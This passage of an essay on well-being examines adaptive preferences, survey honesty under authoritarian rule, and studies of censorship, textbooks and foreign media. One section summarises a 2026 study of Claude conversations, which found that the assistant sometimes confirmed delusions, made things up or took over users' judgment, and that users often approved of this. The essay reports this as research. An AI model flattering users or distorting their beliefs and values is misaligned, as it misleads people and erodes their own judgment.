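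Hawkins applies Christman's test to the wife's childhood. Her parents loved her, but they kept her away from neighbours with other ideas and sent her to a school that taught subservience every day and severely punished girls who thought for themselves. Even if she had stopped to think about this, she probably wouldn't have resisted, because she trusted her parents and didn't yet have values that would make her object. Hawkins finds it plausible that the wife's values are inauthentic, but says this doesn't matter much for the theory of well-being. Whether or not her values are authentic, the wife is choosing badly for herself, and Christman's test doesn't explain why.

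The test works even less well for Mina, who was conditioned as a baby. To imagine her reflecting on the conditioning, we have to give her some values, and the answer will depend on which ones we choose. She would resist if we gave her Ruth's values, but might be grateful for the conditioning if she cared only about quiet evenings.

Rulers could use two further gaps. On Petersen's reading, Sumner's conditions apply only to the parts of a person's life that really matter to her. Politics doesn't matter to Mina, because the nurses conditioned her not to care about it. Her friends and her choir do matter, and she came to love them in the ordinary way. So she seems to pass, since the test doesn't examine the indifference that the conditioning produced.

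Sumner also exempts creatures that can't be informed or autonomous, such as animals and small children, whose enjoyment counts as it stands. That is sensible for a dog, but it suggests that an Epsilon in *Brave New World*, whose brain the technicians stunted before birth, may have a better claim to well-being than a cleverer citizen with the same conditioning. Sumner could reply that the technicians harmed the Epsilon by taking those capacities away. This seems right, though it is hard to explain the harm by anything the Epsilon feels or thinks.

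Sumner's remark about labourers and housewives, taken at face value, could also imply that Mina's contentment doesn't count because she never formed her own values about government. But her distress comes from the conditioning too. If feelings produced by conditioning don't count, then her unease when her friends argue about an election doesn't make her worse off, and that seems as wrong as the toy gun case.

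Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism, in which well-being depends on the person's own attitudes. Hawkins thinks that subjective theories may have to weaken or give up the idea that individuals are the final authority on their own well-being. The difficulty in Mina's case is that every test eventually relies on her opinion, part of which somebody else decided in advance.

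### Goods that do not depend on wanting

An objective-list theory avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't leave the verdict to Mina. The best-known list of this general kind is Martha Nussbaum's, although she offers it as a minimum that a decent political order must secure for everyone, which is not quite the same as a theory of well-being. It has ten entries:

- life of a normal length
- bodily health
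- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, such as being able to love and to feel justified anger
- practical reason, which means being able to form and examine one's own idea of a good life
- affiliation with other people, including self-respect
- living with concern for other species
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

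Generous rulers could supply a good deal of this to a powerless population. Mina has her health, her friends and her choir. But control over one's environment includes taking part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, and rulers can't supply that and keep all their power. It also includes a right to seek work on an equal basis with others, which rulers could perhaps provide by making sure that hardly anybody has a job, since nearly everyone would then be in the same position. They would also have trouble with free speech and assembly, which come under other headings.

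The entries on Nussbaum's list are capabilities, meaning real opportunities that people don't have to use. In Sen's standard example, a person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. Similarly, a citizen who chooses never to vote is in a different position from one who can't. So Nussbaum can object to the rulers without telling Mina to go to meetings.

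She also distinguishes a person's internal abilities from the outside conditions that let her use them. Suppose the rulers held honest elections. Mina could walk to the polling station, but she might feel too uneasy to follow the campaign. She would then have the outside conditions for political choice but lack some of the internal abilities. If the nurses had left her only mildly bored by politics, it would be harder to say that she lacked anything, since plenty of people in democracies find politics dull and can still vote.

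Unlike Sumner's view, this objection doesn't require consulting an earlier Mina, but it depends heavily on what goes on the list. A list of only health, pleasure, knowledge and friendship would give little reason to object to her life. The rulers would prefer that shorter list, so someone has to argue for including political control. One argument is that people with no control can easily lose everything else, but that makes control a safeguard rather than a good in itself. Nussbaum's supporters can add that it is degrading for adults to live entirely at other people's discretion, however kindly they are treated. This is plausible, but Mina doesn't feel degraded, and the argument won't persuade a hedonist.

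Sen declined to fix a list of the capabilities that matter. He wanted each society to decide, by public reasoning, which to include and how much weight to give each. That is attractive where people can argue freely. But where rulers run the schools and the news, it would let them determine the list indirectly, since a public that finds politics boring is unlikely to vote to include political participation.

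### Who is entitled to say so?

Mina might find all this insulting, because she likes her life and strangers are telling her that it lacks something she has never missed. She would be accusing them of paternalism, which has a bad history. Colonial officials and husbands have often been sure they knew what was good for people who disagreed with them.

The charge is especially strong in the case of disability. Hawkins notes in *Faring Well* that negative attitudes towards cognitive disability come partly from the conviction that such lives are less good to live, and she thinks we need to ask whether that conviction is justified. A wheelchair user who says he lives well may be told that he has simply adapted. But the only reason to treat his satisfaction as an adjustment to something bad is a prior belief that life in a wheelchair is bad, which he denies, so the argument is circular. Critics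 of Mina's life can make the same mistake if their only evidence is that her wants fit her circumstances.

Nearly everybody's wants adapt to their circumstances to some extent. Most children who want to be professional footballers give up the idea by sixteen or so, and few of them are worse off for it. If someone has thought about such a change and is happy to stand by it, her new wants seem to deserve as much respect as her old ones. So calling a preference adaptive does not discredit it.

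But the wheelchair user, unlike Mina, says that his life is good after hearing the opposite view and rejecting it. He lives among people who can walk, has probably heard many times that his life must be worse than theirs, and may remember walking. Mina agrees with the only view that her rulers let her grow up with. We can therefore give his testimony a great deal of weight and hers less, without assuming anything about whose life is better.

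It also matters whom the critics want to stop. Interfering with Mina for her own good is paternalistic, but telling the rulers to leave babies alone interferes only with the rulers. Even if we think a contented person is missing something, we may have no business forcing it on her. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, makes a similar distinction. He criticises John Stuart Mill for passing over the complexities of polygamous marriages that women entered voluntarily, but says that whether the state should intervene in them is a very tricky question.

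This limits what anyone could do for Mina now. Reformers who conditioned her to love politics would be treating her as the nurses did. They could give her newspapers that the rulers don't control, treatment for her unease if she wanted it, and a vote, and then leave her alone, even if she ignored all of it and went to choir practice.

List theorists can also accept that there is more than one good way to live. In *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, Kraut (2013) agrees with Sumner that many kinds of life are good for people, but rejects Sumner's rule that a theory of well-being must not rank some kinds of life above others. A list can leave room for both Mina the singer and her neighbour the agitator, but it is harder to reconcile with a rule that nobody may become an agitator.

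The table applies each theory to a population of people like Mina, who are comfortable, content and conditioned. The last column gives the easiest way for rulers to get a good verdict without giving up power.

| Theory | Are these people living well? | Easiest way for rulers to get a good verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, if they really enjoy their lives and haven't just gone quiet | Supply pleasure by any means, including drugs |
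| Desire satisfaction | Yes on the simple version, because they get what they want. Versions that exclude or discount some wants may disagree | Remove the wants that are hard to meet |
| Authentic happiness | Unclear. No, if their values have to be their own throughout. Probably yes, if only the parts of life they care about have to pass | Condition people in infancy not to care about politics |
| Objective list | Partly. They may have health, friendship and play, but they lack control over their environment if that is on the list | Argue for a list without political control |

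## What people's reports of satisfaction can show

Rulers who had promised everyone a good life would probably offer a survey as proof that they had kept their word. Suppose 94% of the population tell interviewers that they are satisfied. To get from that figure to the conclusion that people are living well, the rulers need three steps:

1. People who say they are satisfied feel satisfied.
2. People who feel satisfied are getting what they want.
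3. People who get what they want are living well.

Any of these steps can fail while the other two hold. A frightened man can say he is satisfied when he isn't. Ruth can feel that she has a say after a rigged election. Mina gets everything she wants, but the nurses made sure she would never want a vote.

Not everyone needs every step of the inference from survey answers to well-being. A hedonist can stop once she knows how people feel. An objective-list theorist can inspect the hospitals and schools directly and treat the survey as minor evidence. But the survey is no use to anyone without some reason to think people answered honestly.

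### From what people say to what they feel

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for publicly stating a want or opinion that one does not privately hold. He used it to explain why the Soviet Union fell apart so quickly. Suppose ten people in an office all dislike the government. Anna is willing to complain even if nobody else does, Ben once one other person has, Carl once two have, and so on up to the tenth. A pollster who visits before anyone has complained finds ten supporters. Once Anna complains, the other nine may follow within days. Without Anna, they might have gone on praising the government for years.

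People don't have to fear prison to do this. Ruth might call herself satisfied for the same reason that a lodger praises the cooking.

Researchers can estimate how many people are hiding an opinion, without finding out who they are, by running a list experiment. Suppose they randomly split 2,000 people into two equal groups. One group reads three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and each person reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. The average answer is 1.4. The other group reads the same three statements plus "I support the government", and the average answer is 2.05. Because the split was random, the harmless statements should account for about 1.4 in both groups, and the remaining 0.65 means that about 65% of people agree with the added statement. If 90% said they supported the government when asked directly, about 25% were hiding their opinion.

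Researchers can't tell whether someone who answers "two" supports the government, but they know that someone who answers "four" does and someone who answers "none" doesn't. They therefore pick harmless statements that few people would accept or reject all together. The method is also imprecise. If people's answers typically differ from the average by about 0.9, the estimate of 65% has a margin of error of about eight points, compared with little more than one point for a direct question to the same 2,000 people.

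Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects the results of several list experiments. In a 2013 survey, Wenfang Tang found that trust in the national government was only 4 points lower than the direct answers implied. Later teams, using methods that Hickel considers more robust, found that 62% trusted national leaders and 66% had confidence in the national government. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) confirmed that people exaggerate their trust in the central government but that a majority do trust it. Hickel gives their estimates as 77% for the central government and 67% for local government.

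Tang may have found a small gap partly because people didn't feel anonymous. Interviewers in China have seen respondents count off the statements on their fingers.

The widest gaps come from two online surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 people. In the June survey, 94% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping, but the list experiments put his support between 65% and 70%. The gap was even wider for questions about protest. Of the people who said directly that they would not join a protest, only 8% gave fear as their reason. The list experiments suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting.

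Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) got a different result in Russia. For *Is Putin's popularity real?*, they ran list experiments in early 2015, in which one group saw the names of three political figures and the other saw the same three plus Vladimir Putin. They estimated his support at about 80%, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly. Speaking at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, Timothy Frye put the share of people who were not honest about Putin at 6 to 7% in the first experiment and 8 to 9% in a repeat. So most of Putin's popularity at the time seems to have been sincere.

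Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, tried again between late 2020 and mid-2022, and this time the list estimates of Putin's support were 10 to 20 points below the polls. More people may have been hiding their views, but the method may also have lowered the estimates. The researchers also ran a list with Fidel Castro as the added name, assuming that no Russian is afraid to give an opinion of Castro. They report in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, that 60% supported Castro when asked directly and that the list estimate was nine points lower. Fear can't explain that gap, so it seems that adding a name to a list can lower the estimate by itself, perhaps because people count less carefully. If the Putin lists had the same fault, it would explain between half and nearly all of the gap in his support. Frye and colleagues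 cautiously concluded that he was about as popular as the polls suggested. iStories (2024), a Russian investigative outlet, reports that monthly Levada Center polls found 85 to 87% approval that year, but those polls asked people directly, and the list experiments stop in 2022.

The Castro result is also a reason to be careful about the Chinese figures. If the Chinese lists were off by nine points too, the gap in Xi's support would shrink from about 27 points to about 18. But people who worried that the authorities were monitoring an online survey may have given safe answers even in the lists, which would hide dissent. Nobody knows which error is larger. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor pooled 21 studies and found that people overstate their support for authoritarian governments by 14 points on average, a reasonable first guess for a country that nobody has studied.

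Even a perfect list experiment could detect only people who conceal what they think. Daniel sincerely doesn't want to vote, because his tutor told him only about the elections that went badly, and he would tell researchers so in a list experiment or face to face. A small gap between public and private answers may therefore mean that the government has earned its support, or that it has shaped people's wants so thoroughly that they have nothing left to hide. As rulers got better at shaping preferences, the gap would shrink and they would look more honest.

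### Feeling well and being well

Health is a good test of the rest of the chain because doctors can check what people say about it. Sen (2002) compares the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar in *Health*, a *BMJ* editorial. Kerala had nearly universal literacy among the young, the highest life expectancy in India (about 74 years), and by far the highest rate of reported illness of any Indian state. Bihar had low life expectancy, very poor schools and clinics, and one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three places and the United States the sickest.

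Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and access to doctors are better at recognising their own illnesses, and that people without them may mistake a treatable condition for a natural state. *The medicalisation of old age* (Ebrahim, 2002) gives a British example of the same error. In the 1930s the doctor Marjory Warren showed that old people in workhouse wards had treatable diseases, and that many of the apparent social problems there came from poor medical care. With treatment and rehabilitation, patients could go home.

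Illness of this kind can make either of the later steps in the chain fail. A man in Bihar has high blood pressure but can't feel it. He wants to be healthy and believes he is, so he is satisfied although his want is unmet. His neighbour is breathless at fifty and thinks everyone her age is. She doesn't want treatment because it has never occurred to her that it might exist. She may be getting everything she wants, but she isn't living as well as she could.

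The comparison between states is weaker evidence than it looks. The figures for reported illness come from the mid-1970s in India and the mid-1980s in the United States, but the life expectancies come from the mid-1990s. Some of the extra illness in Kerala may be real, because people who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases, and good doctors keep sick people alive. Sen points out that Keralans also report more illness at the same age, so longer lives alone don't explain the difference, but good medical care still could.

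Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, avoid these problems by comparing people's answers with diagnostic tests of the same people. They found that Indians substantially under-report high blood pressure and lung disease. The pattern among rich and poor Indians is similar to the one among the states. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023), wealthier people report more illness, although life expectancy and death rates suggest that poorer people are sicker.

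People do know something about their own health. Onur and Velamuri note that people's overall ratings of their health reliably predict when they will die. The errors are largest where someone needs a doctor or a textbook to know what is wrong. Likewise, Ruth is a good judge of whether her flat is cold, but a worse judge of whether officials count her vote or whether her companion changes the subject on purpose.

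An outsider can check some of those things for her. No test directly measures how well someone is living, but an inspector can find out whether the clinic is open and whether the election was honest, and compare the findings with what people believe. This would reveal the mistake of the man with high blood pressure. It might not reveal his neighbour's, because she is right about her own breathing and wrong about what other people's lungs are like.

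### What an eight out of ten means

A further problem with rating scales is that people's ratings can change even when their lives haven't. Suppose Ruth rated her life 6 out of 10 five years ago and rates it 8 today. Her life may have improved. But she may also have started comparing herself with her grandparents instead of with people abroad. She may care less about politics, so her lack of political power no longer lowers her rating. Or she may use the numbers more generously, as a teacher's marks can drift upwards over a career.

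Ruth gives the same answer whether she has started using the numbers more generously or has come to care less about politics. The first change leaves her life as it was. The second is a real change in her, and theories of well-being disagree about whether it has made her life better.

Survey researchers can partly correct for this by asking people to rate a fictional person's life as well as their own. Suppose Ruth's rating of her own life has risen by two points in five years. Over the same period, her rating of the fictional Sofia, who has a warm flat, a good doctor and no influence over her government, has risen from 5 to 7. Sofia hasn't changed, so Ruth's standard must have moved by about two points, as much as her rating of her own life has risen. She may have stopped caring about politics, or she may just be rating everyone more generously. The researchers could find out by adding Tara,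 who has a cold flat and a vote that counts. Tara's rating should also rise if Ruth has become more generous in general, but it should stay the same or fall if she has lost interest in voting.

Groups differ in how they use such scales. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used a 1995–96 survey to compare old people's ratings of their own health with more objective signs of disability and illness. The region a woman lived in generally affected how she perceived her health. Chen and Mahal warn that the ratings are hard to interpret because people's expectations influence them. This would be a serious problem in a country where rulers set people's expectations.

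### Approval of conversations with Claude

Researchers rarely have evidence both of people's approval of an influence and of its effect on them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing both for an AI assistant. It examines 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025.

They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that any of three things is true:

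- The person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate.
- The person's value judgments are not authentic to the person's own values.
- The person's actions don't fit those values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead him to believe the forest is scrubland. It could pressure him, without his noticing, into ranking jobs above wildlife, contrary to his own values. Or it could draft a public comment for him that doesn't express his view.

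A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. Another Claude model rated that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe when the assistant confirms a delusion or makes things up. For values, it is severe when the user systematically hands over moral judgment, and for actions, when the user lets the assistant make many decisions in many parts of life.

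Anthropic reports that severe potential for distortion was rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential about 8% of the time. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

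These rates are rough. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of a test set, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model could rate every mild case as moderate and still meet it.

To find out whether people liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether it concerned beliefs, values or actions. People often asked for the answers they got, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and seldom argued with them.

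By contrast, approval was well below average in conversations with signs that users had actually adopted values or acted in ways that were not their own. Some had sent romantic partners or relatives messages written by the assistant and then regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average where users had come to hold false beliefs. These users thanked the assistant for opening their eyes. Some ended relationships or made confrontational accusations, and most went on believing.

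In cases involving values and actions, the users' unhappiness is weak evidence that people notice in the end, because Sharma and colleagues often identified such cases by the user's regret. That method misses people who didn't notice. In the main sample of 1.5 million, they found no case in which someone's value judgments had actually changed in this way. They don't take this to mean that it never happened, since a person can lose touch with her values for years before she realises it. Someone whose companion had changed what she cared about would have no reason to complain to it.

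The results fit the worry about reports fairly well, but they don't fully establish it. People approve of influences that put their beliefs and judgment at risk, and they keep approving when they have been misled without knowing it, but disapprove when they notice. A ruler who judged AI companions by their approval ratings would therefore mostly detect the ones that users had caught misleading them.

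A thumbs up is also a very limited kind of report. Few people give one, and those who do may be unlike everybody else. Anthropic notes that people tend to rate conversations that were unusually good or bad. Because a rating applies to a whole conversation, nobody knows which answer earned it. Nor does it show how the same person would have rated an assistant that told him to make up his own mind. It records a reaction at the time, and people who change their minds a month later are unlikely to go back and revise it. Above all, a rating judges only a conversation, whereas satisfaction surveys ask people about their lives.

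Companies also use people's preferences to train assistants, which could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a system that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over someone's judgment, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. The assistant took over the user's judgment in the chosen answers about as often as in the rest, so on these artificial prompts, a standard preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour much.

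The study also doesn't show how people fare over time, because it looks at each conversation alone. Researchers need to follow people to find that out. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

### Making the answers worth more

A glowing survey is good evidence that people live well only if they would probably have answered differently had they been living badly. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a population is living well. She expects a glowing survey 90% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. A glowing survey should then raise her estimate to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. But if the rulers can produce a glowing survey 90% of the time however badly people live, she should stay at 50%, because the survey is equally likely either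 way. If some safeguard cut the rulers' success rate when people live badly from 90% to 60%, a glowing survey should move her to 60%.

Anonymity can keep fear from distorting people's answers, but only if they believe in it, and people who talk to state-run companions all day have little reason to. The companions would be terrible interviewers because they can identify each respondent and have records of earlier conversations. Paper forms in a locked box might work better than any more sophisticated survey design, if someone other than the rulers held the key.

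Someone independent of the government should probably also write the questions. Authoritarian governments usually keep sensitive political topics off surveys, so people can't report what they want on those topics. China Leadership Monitor notes that scholars have still surveyed political attitudes in China since the 1980s, though Xi's government has made research harder. Independent surveyors could ask Ruth whether she wants a say and whether she thinks she has one. They could also add a figure like Castro to their lists to check for errors, ask her to rate Sofia's life, and publish results that embarrass the government. But if they need a permit every year, they may learn which questions to avoid without being told.

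Anonymity and independence mostly help people answer honestly, so they make little difference for Daniel, who already does. Researchers would have to ask him again after he had learned about the alternatives. They could choose 2,000 people at random and give half of them two years of access to foreign news, to tutors the rulers don't control, and to people who live under elected governments. Then they could ask both halves the same questions. Economists have tried something similar by giving Chinese students uncensored internet access.

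If satisfaction stays at 94% in the half that saw nothing new and falls to 60% in the other half, that would be strong evidence that much of the original contentment depended on what people didn't know. The rulers could object that the foreign tutors had manipulated people in the other direction, but this is hard to defend if the tutors disagree with each other.

If people used their access and satisfaction stays at 94% in both halves, the rulers have a better case than before. Ruth's answer would be hard to dismiss if she had read the foreign papers for two years and still preferred her show, but Mina's would prove little if she had never opened them.

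## What states have done to beliefs and wants through media and schools

In 2015 the economists Chen and Yang began an experiment on university students in Beijing. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they asked whether George Orwell or Aldous Huxley had described censorship more accurately. They quote the critic Neil Postman, who wrote that Orwell feared people who would ban books, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one.

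Evidence from China partly supports both. The Great Firewall, the government's system for blocking foreign websites, blocks Google, YouTube, the BBC and the *New York Times*. But in 2015 anyone could get around it with software that was free or cost up to $25 a month, and the government mostly left users alone. Only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought such software.

Experiments like this can change what people believe, which policies or governments they favour, or their basic wants, meaning the things they want for their own sake. News often changes people's beliefs, and so the government they favour, without changing their basic wants. The story about elections and civil war would affect Ruth in this way, since she would still want to be safe.

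### The Beijing experiment

Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates, most of them from one of China's top universities. They followed the 331 who already had software for getting around the Firewall, but left them out of the experiment. They randomly divided the other 1,476 into groups.

| Group | Students | Free uncensored internet for 18 months | Encouragement for 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
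| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

For the first two months, the encouragement consisted of newsletters about foreign news sites and how differently they covered sensitive events. Over the next two months, students could take four quizzes, each with a $2.50 prize, and find the answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. The encouragement-only group got the same messages but couldn't open the sites. Its members ended up almost identical to the control group, so the messages alone don't explain the results.

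Only 55% of the access-only students ever switched the software on. Chen and Yang had also offered 100 students a free subscription to a Chinese video service in the same way, and 86% switched it on within a week, so the access-only students were not just ignoring their email. Those who used the software regularly spent over an hour a day on foreign sites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

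The quizzes changed what students read, but the newsletters did not. Students with access and encouragement went from reading almost nothing in the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, a substantial amount given that the paper's paying subscribers in America averaged only 12.9 minutes on its website. The students also kept reading after the prizes stopped. *Breaching the Great Firewall* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that two months later, in the week of the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, they spent about nine minutes on the site, compared with about two for students with access only.

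A year after the last quiz, they were 42% more likely than the other students to have heard of recent protests in Hong Kong and elsewhere in Greater China. Hardly anyone in any group claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which Chen and Yang had made up. They also predicted that the Chinese economy would grow 0.9 percentage points more slowly than the other students did, knowing they would be paid for accurate guesses. But they predicted faster growth in America, which was further from its recent record, so reading a foreign paper didn't make all their beliefs more accurate.

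Their political opinions changed too. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the published article, reports that they rated the government's economic performance 1.25 points lower on a ten-point scale and its political performance 1.31 points lower, and that their trust in the central government was 21% lower. They were more likely to say that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental changes.

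The effect on their basic wants is less clear. They became more likely to say that living in a democracy was important to them, and this was the closest Chen and Yang came to asking about Ruth's want for a say. The share planning to apply to foreign graduate schools rose by 13.5 percentage points, from about 21%. But they were no more likely to protest or to vote for their local People's Congress. A student who plans to leave may have wanted the same things all along, such as a good career in a well-run country, and only changed her mind about where to find them.

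When the free subscriptions ran out, about 23% of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid a discounted $4.50 a month to keep theirs. Fewer than 1% of the control group bought one. News was only part of the attraction, since about a fifth of the access-only students also intended to keep some kind of access, and hardly any of them had read foreign news.

### Why the students hadn't wanted to read the news

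Fear doesn't explain the students' behavior well. A student who won every quiz earned $10 in total, which is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks reading a newspaper could ruin her. The students also knew the software logged their browsing, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women who took part used it to look at pornography at least once.

Fewer than 1% of the students said they hadn't known about censorship, but Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they were missing. Most assumed that someone who had read about an event in a domestic paper would learn little more from a foreign one, and they changed their minds only after reading a foreign paper. Chen and Yang can't rule out other explanations, such as habit or the one-off mental effort of getting used to a new site.

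Yang thinks the students' low demand was itself at least partly a product of censorship. He told the American Economic Association that growing up with a blocked internet could be a powerful reason for not wanting foreign news. A blocked newspaper can't advertise or appear in anyone's social media feed, so people have few chances to discover that they like it. State campaigns about the bias of the Western press may also put people off.

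But the experiment doesn't prove this, because it had no comparison group of Chinese students who had grown up without censorship. Many people in free countries never read foreign newspapers either, and Chen and Yang accept that a few paid quizzes might create lasting readers anywhere. The results show more directly that the students came to want something they hadn't wanted before, and that the government hadn't needed threats to keep them from wanting it.

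The Chinese government uses force, or the threat of it, against publishers. It puts much less pressure on readers, who are more numerous and harder to watch. *Normalization of Censorship* (Tony Zirui Yang, 2025) finds that when a government also censors everyday, non-political material, people come to see censorship as normal and less severe. For example, someone used to having dating shows and pop songs censored may not find it unusual when a news report is censored too.

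Chen and Yang describe this arrangement as robust to free access alone but fragile when access is combined with the quizzes. They used a simple model to estimate how many students would know about the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak about offshore wealth. Giving every student free access raised the share by only 3 points. Adding the quizzes for everyone raised it by another 30 points, to 98%, and it stayed above 90% when students had to pay for access themselves. About half of the gain came from roommates telling each other.

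The model assumes that the government would not react, but Chen and Yang say that giving everyone access would probably provoke a crackdown. So the system is fragile only if someone can get a whole population to try the alternative before the rulers notice.

Taking away something people already like can also make them want what is blocked. When the Chinese government blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got software to get around the block. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that this increased access to forbidden material, because people who got the software for Instagram could now read other blocked sites too. If Ruth's rulers wanted to cut off her foreign news, they would have done better to do it before she had seen any.

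### How far the Beijing results carry

The students in the experiment may have been more open to foreign news than other Chinese people. They were young and good with technology. The main university had a liberal reputation, and 22% of participants there already had software to get around the Firewall. But the students were also well informed to start with and had more to gain from the existing system, which could have made them less open. The effects were larger among students from poorer families and those whose parents weren't Communist Party members, so other people might have changed more if they had been induced to read foreign news.

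About a quarter of the students had dropped out of the study by the final survey, though at similar rates in every group. The experiment relied mostly on one newspaper in two eventful years. The overall change was smaller than some of the separate figures suggest. When Chen and Yang ranked the participants on everything they measured, the median student with access and encouragement rose from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

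The students could also leave, which a powerless population could not do. Discontented people who can apply to a university in Boston may have less reason to demand changes at home.

### New textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced new school textbooks explicitly to shape young people's ideology. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2017) examined whether it worked.

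Provinces switched to the new books at different times, which helps separate the books' effect from the many other changes that could make younger students differ from older ones. Suppose one province switches in 2006 and its neighbour in 2008. In the first province, 50% of the last pupils to use the old books trust officials, compared with 58% of pupils a year younger, who used the new ones. In the neighbouring province, where pupils of both ages used the old books, trust rises from 50% to 53%. The new books probably account for 5 points of the first province's 8-point rise, because trust rose by 3 points in the neighbouring province without them.

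Cantoni and colleagues used this method on a survey of about 2,000 students at Peking University, comparing many provinces and years instead of two of each. They found that the new textbooks were associated with more trust in government officials, changed views about democracy and political participation in China, and more scepticism about free markets. The government had set out to change these views. The evidence on whether the students behaved differently was mixed.

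The result is striking because these students were among the cleverest in the country, and many must have known that the government wanted to influence them. But students learn textbooks for exams, and some might have repeated the textbook's answers in the survey out of habit. Those who did come to trust officials may have the same basic wants as before. For example, they may have always wanted honest officials and now think more officials are honest.

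This design could not detect a change that affected all provinces together. Chinese schools also taught political lessons before 2004, and pupils in every province took them. If those lessons had made everybody less interested in voting, comparing the effects of the old and new textbooks would not show it.

### West German television

Before 1990 most East Germans could pick up television from West Germany, which was richer and held free elections. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used surveys that the East German state had kept secret. They found that people who watched the western channels were happier with their lives in the East and backed their government more strongly, contrary to what one might expect.

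To reach this result, they couldn't just compare viewers with non-viewers, since people who dislike their government may be keener on foreign television in the first place. Instead, they compared places that received the signal with places that didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people watch and 58% are satisfied in places with a signal, while 10% watch and 50% are satisfied in places without one. The signal raises viewing by 80 percentage points and satisfaction by 8, so watching makes a person about 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points more likely to be satisfied. The calculation works if the places are otherwise alike. East Germans may well have been afraid to answer honestly, but that would explain the gap in satisfaction only if people were more afraid in the places with a signal.

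Kern and Hainmueller attribute the result to East Germans watching West German television mainly for entertainment. This is rather like Ruth's nightly show, except that the regime's enemies supplied the programs, at no cost to the regime. Viewers already wanted to be entertained, and the programs met that want. The regime seems to have gained more contented citizens without changing any of their basic wants.

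It also explains why foreign media had opposite effects in Beijing and in East Germany. The quizzes in Beijing directed students to articles about polluted water, inequality and labour unrest, while East Germans could choose what to watch after work. The access-only students in Beijing made much the same choice when they bypassed the firewall to use YouTube. Both governments left gaps in their controls, and in practice the East German authorities let people buy the aerials they needed. These gaps may have done the governments no harm when people used them to relax.

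The contentment didn't save the regime, which collapsed in 1989 and 1990. In *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern found no evidence that West German television played an important part in mobilising the protesters. They are wary of broad claims that the media can help bring people into the streets elsewhere.

### Attitudes after reunification

These effects would matter less if they faded as soon as the rulers left. Germany provides a test of whether they last, because it was divided between two very different economic systems from 1945 to 1990 and then reunited.

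Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that East Germans also favoured more redistribution, and that this held after accounting for people's economic incentives, so it wasn't only that East Germans were poorer and stood to gain. Older people, who had lived under communism for longer, differed most from their western counterparts. The gap was closing, but Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

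That may have been optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) finds that East Germans still favored redistribution more than West Germans did 27 years after reunification, and that the gap was closing more and more slowly. It existed even among people born after 1990, who seem to have picked up the preference from their parents.

These are mainly policy opinions, though they last much longer than a rating of last year's government. A pensioner in Leipzig and another in Munich may both want security in old age and disagree only about whether the state should provide it. But someone who has counted on the state all her life may well come to value being looked after by it for its own sake. It is hard to tell from the surveys whether people value state support in this way or only as a means to security.

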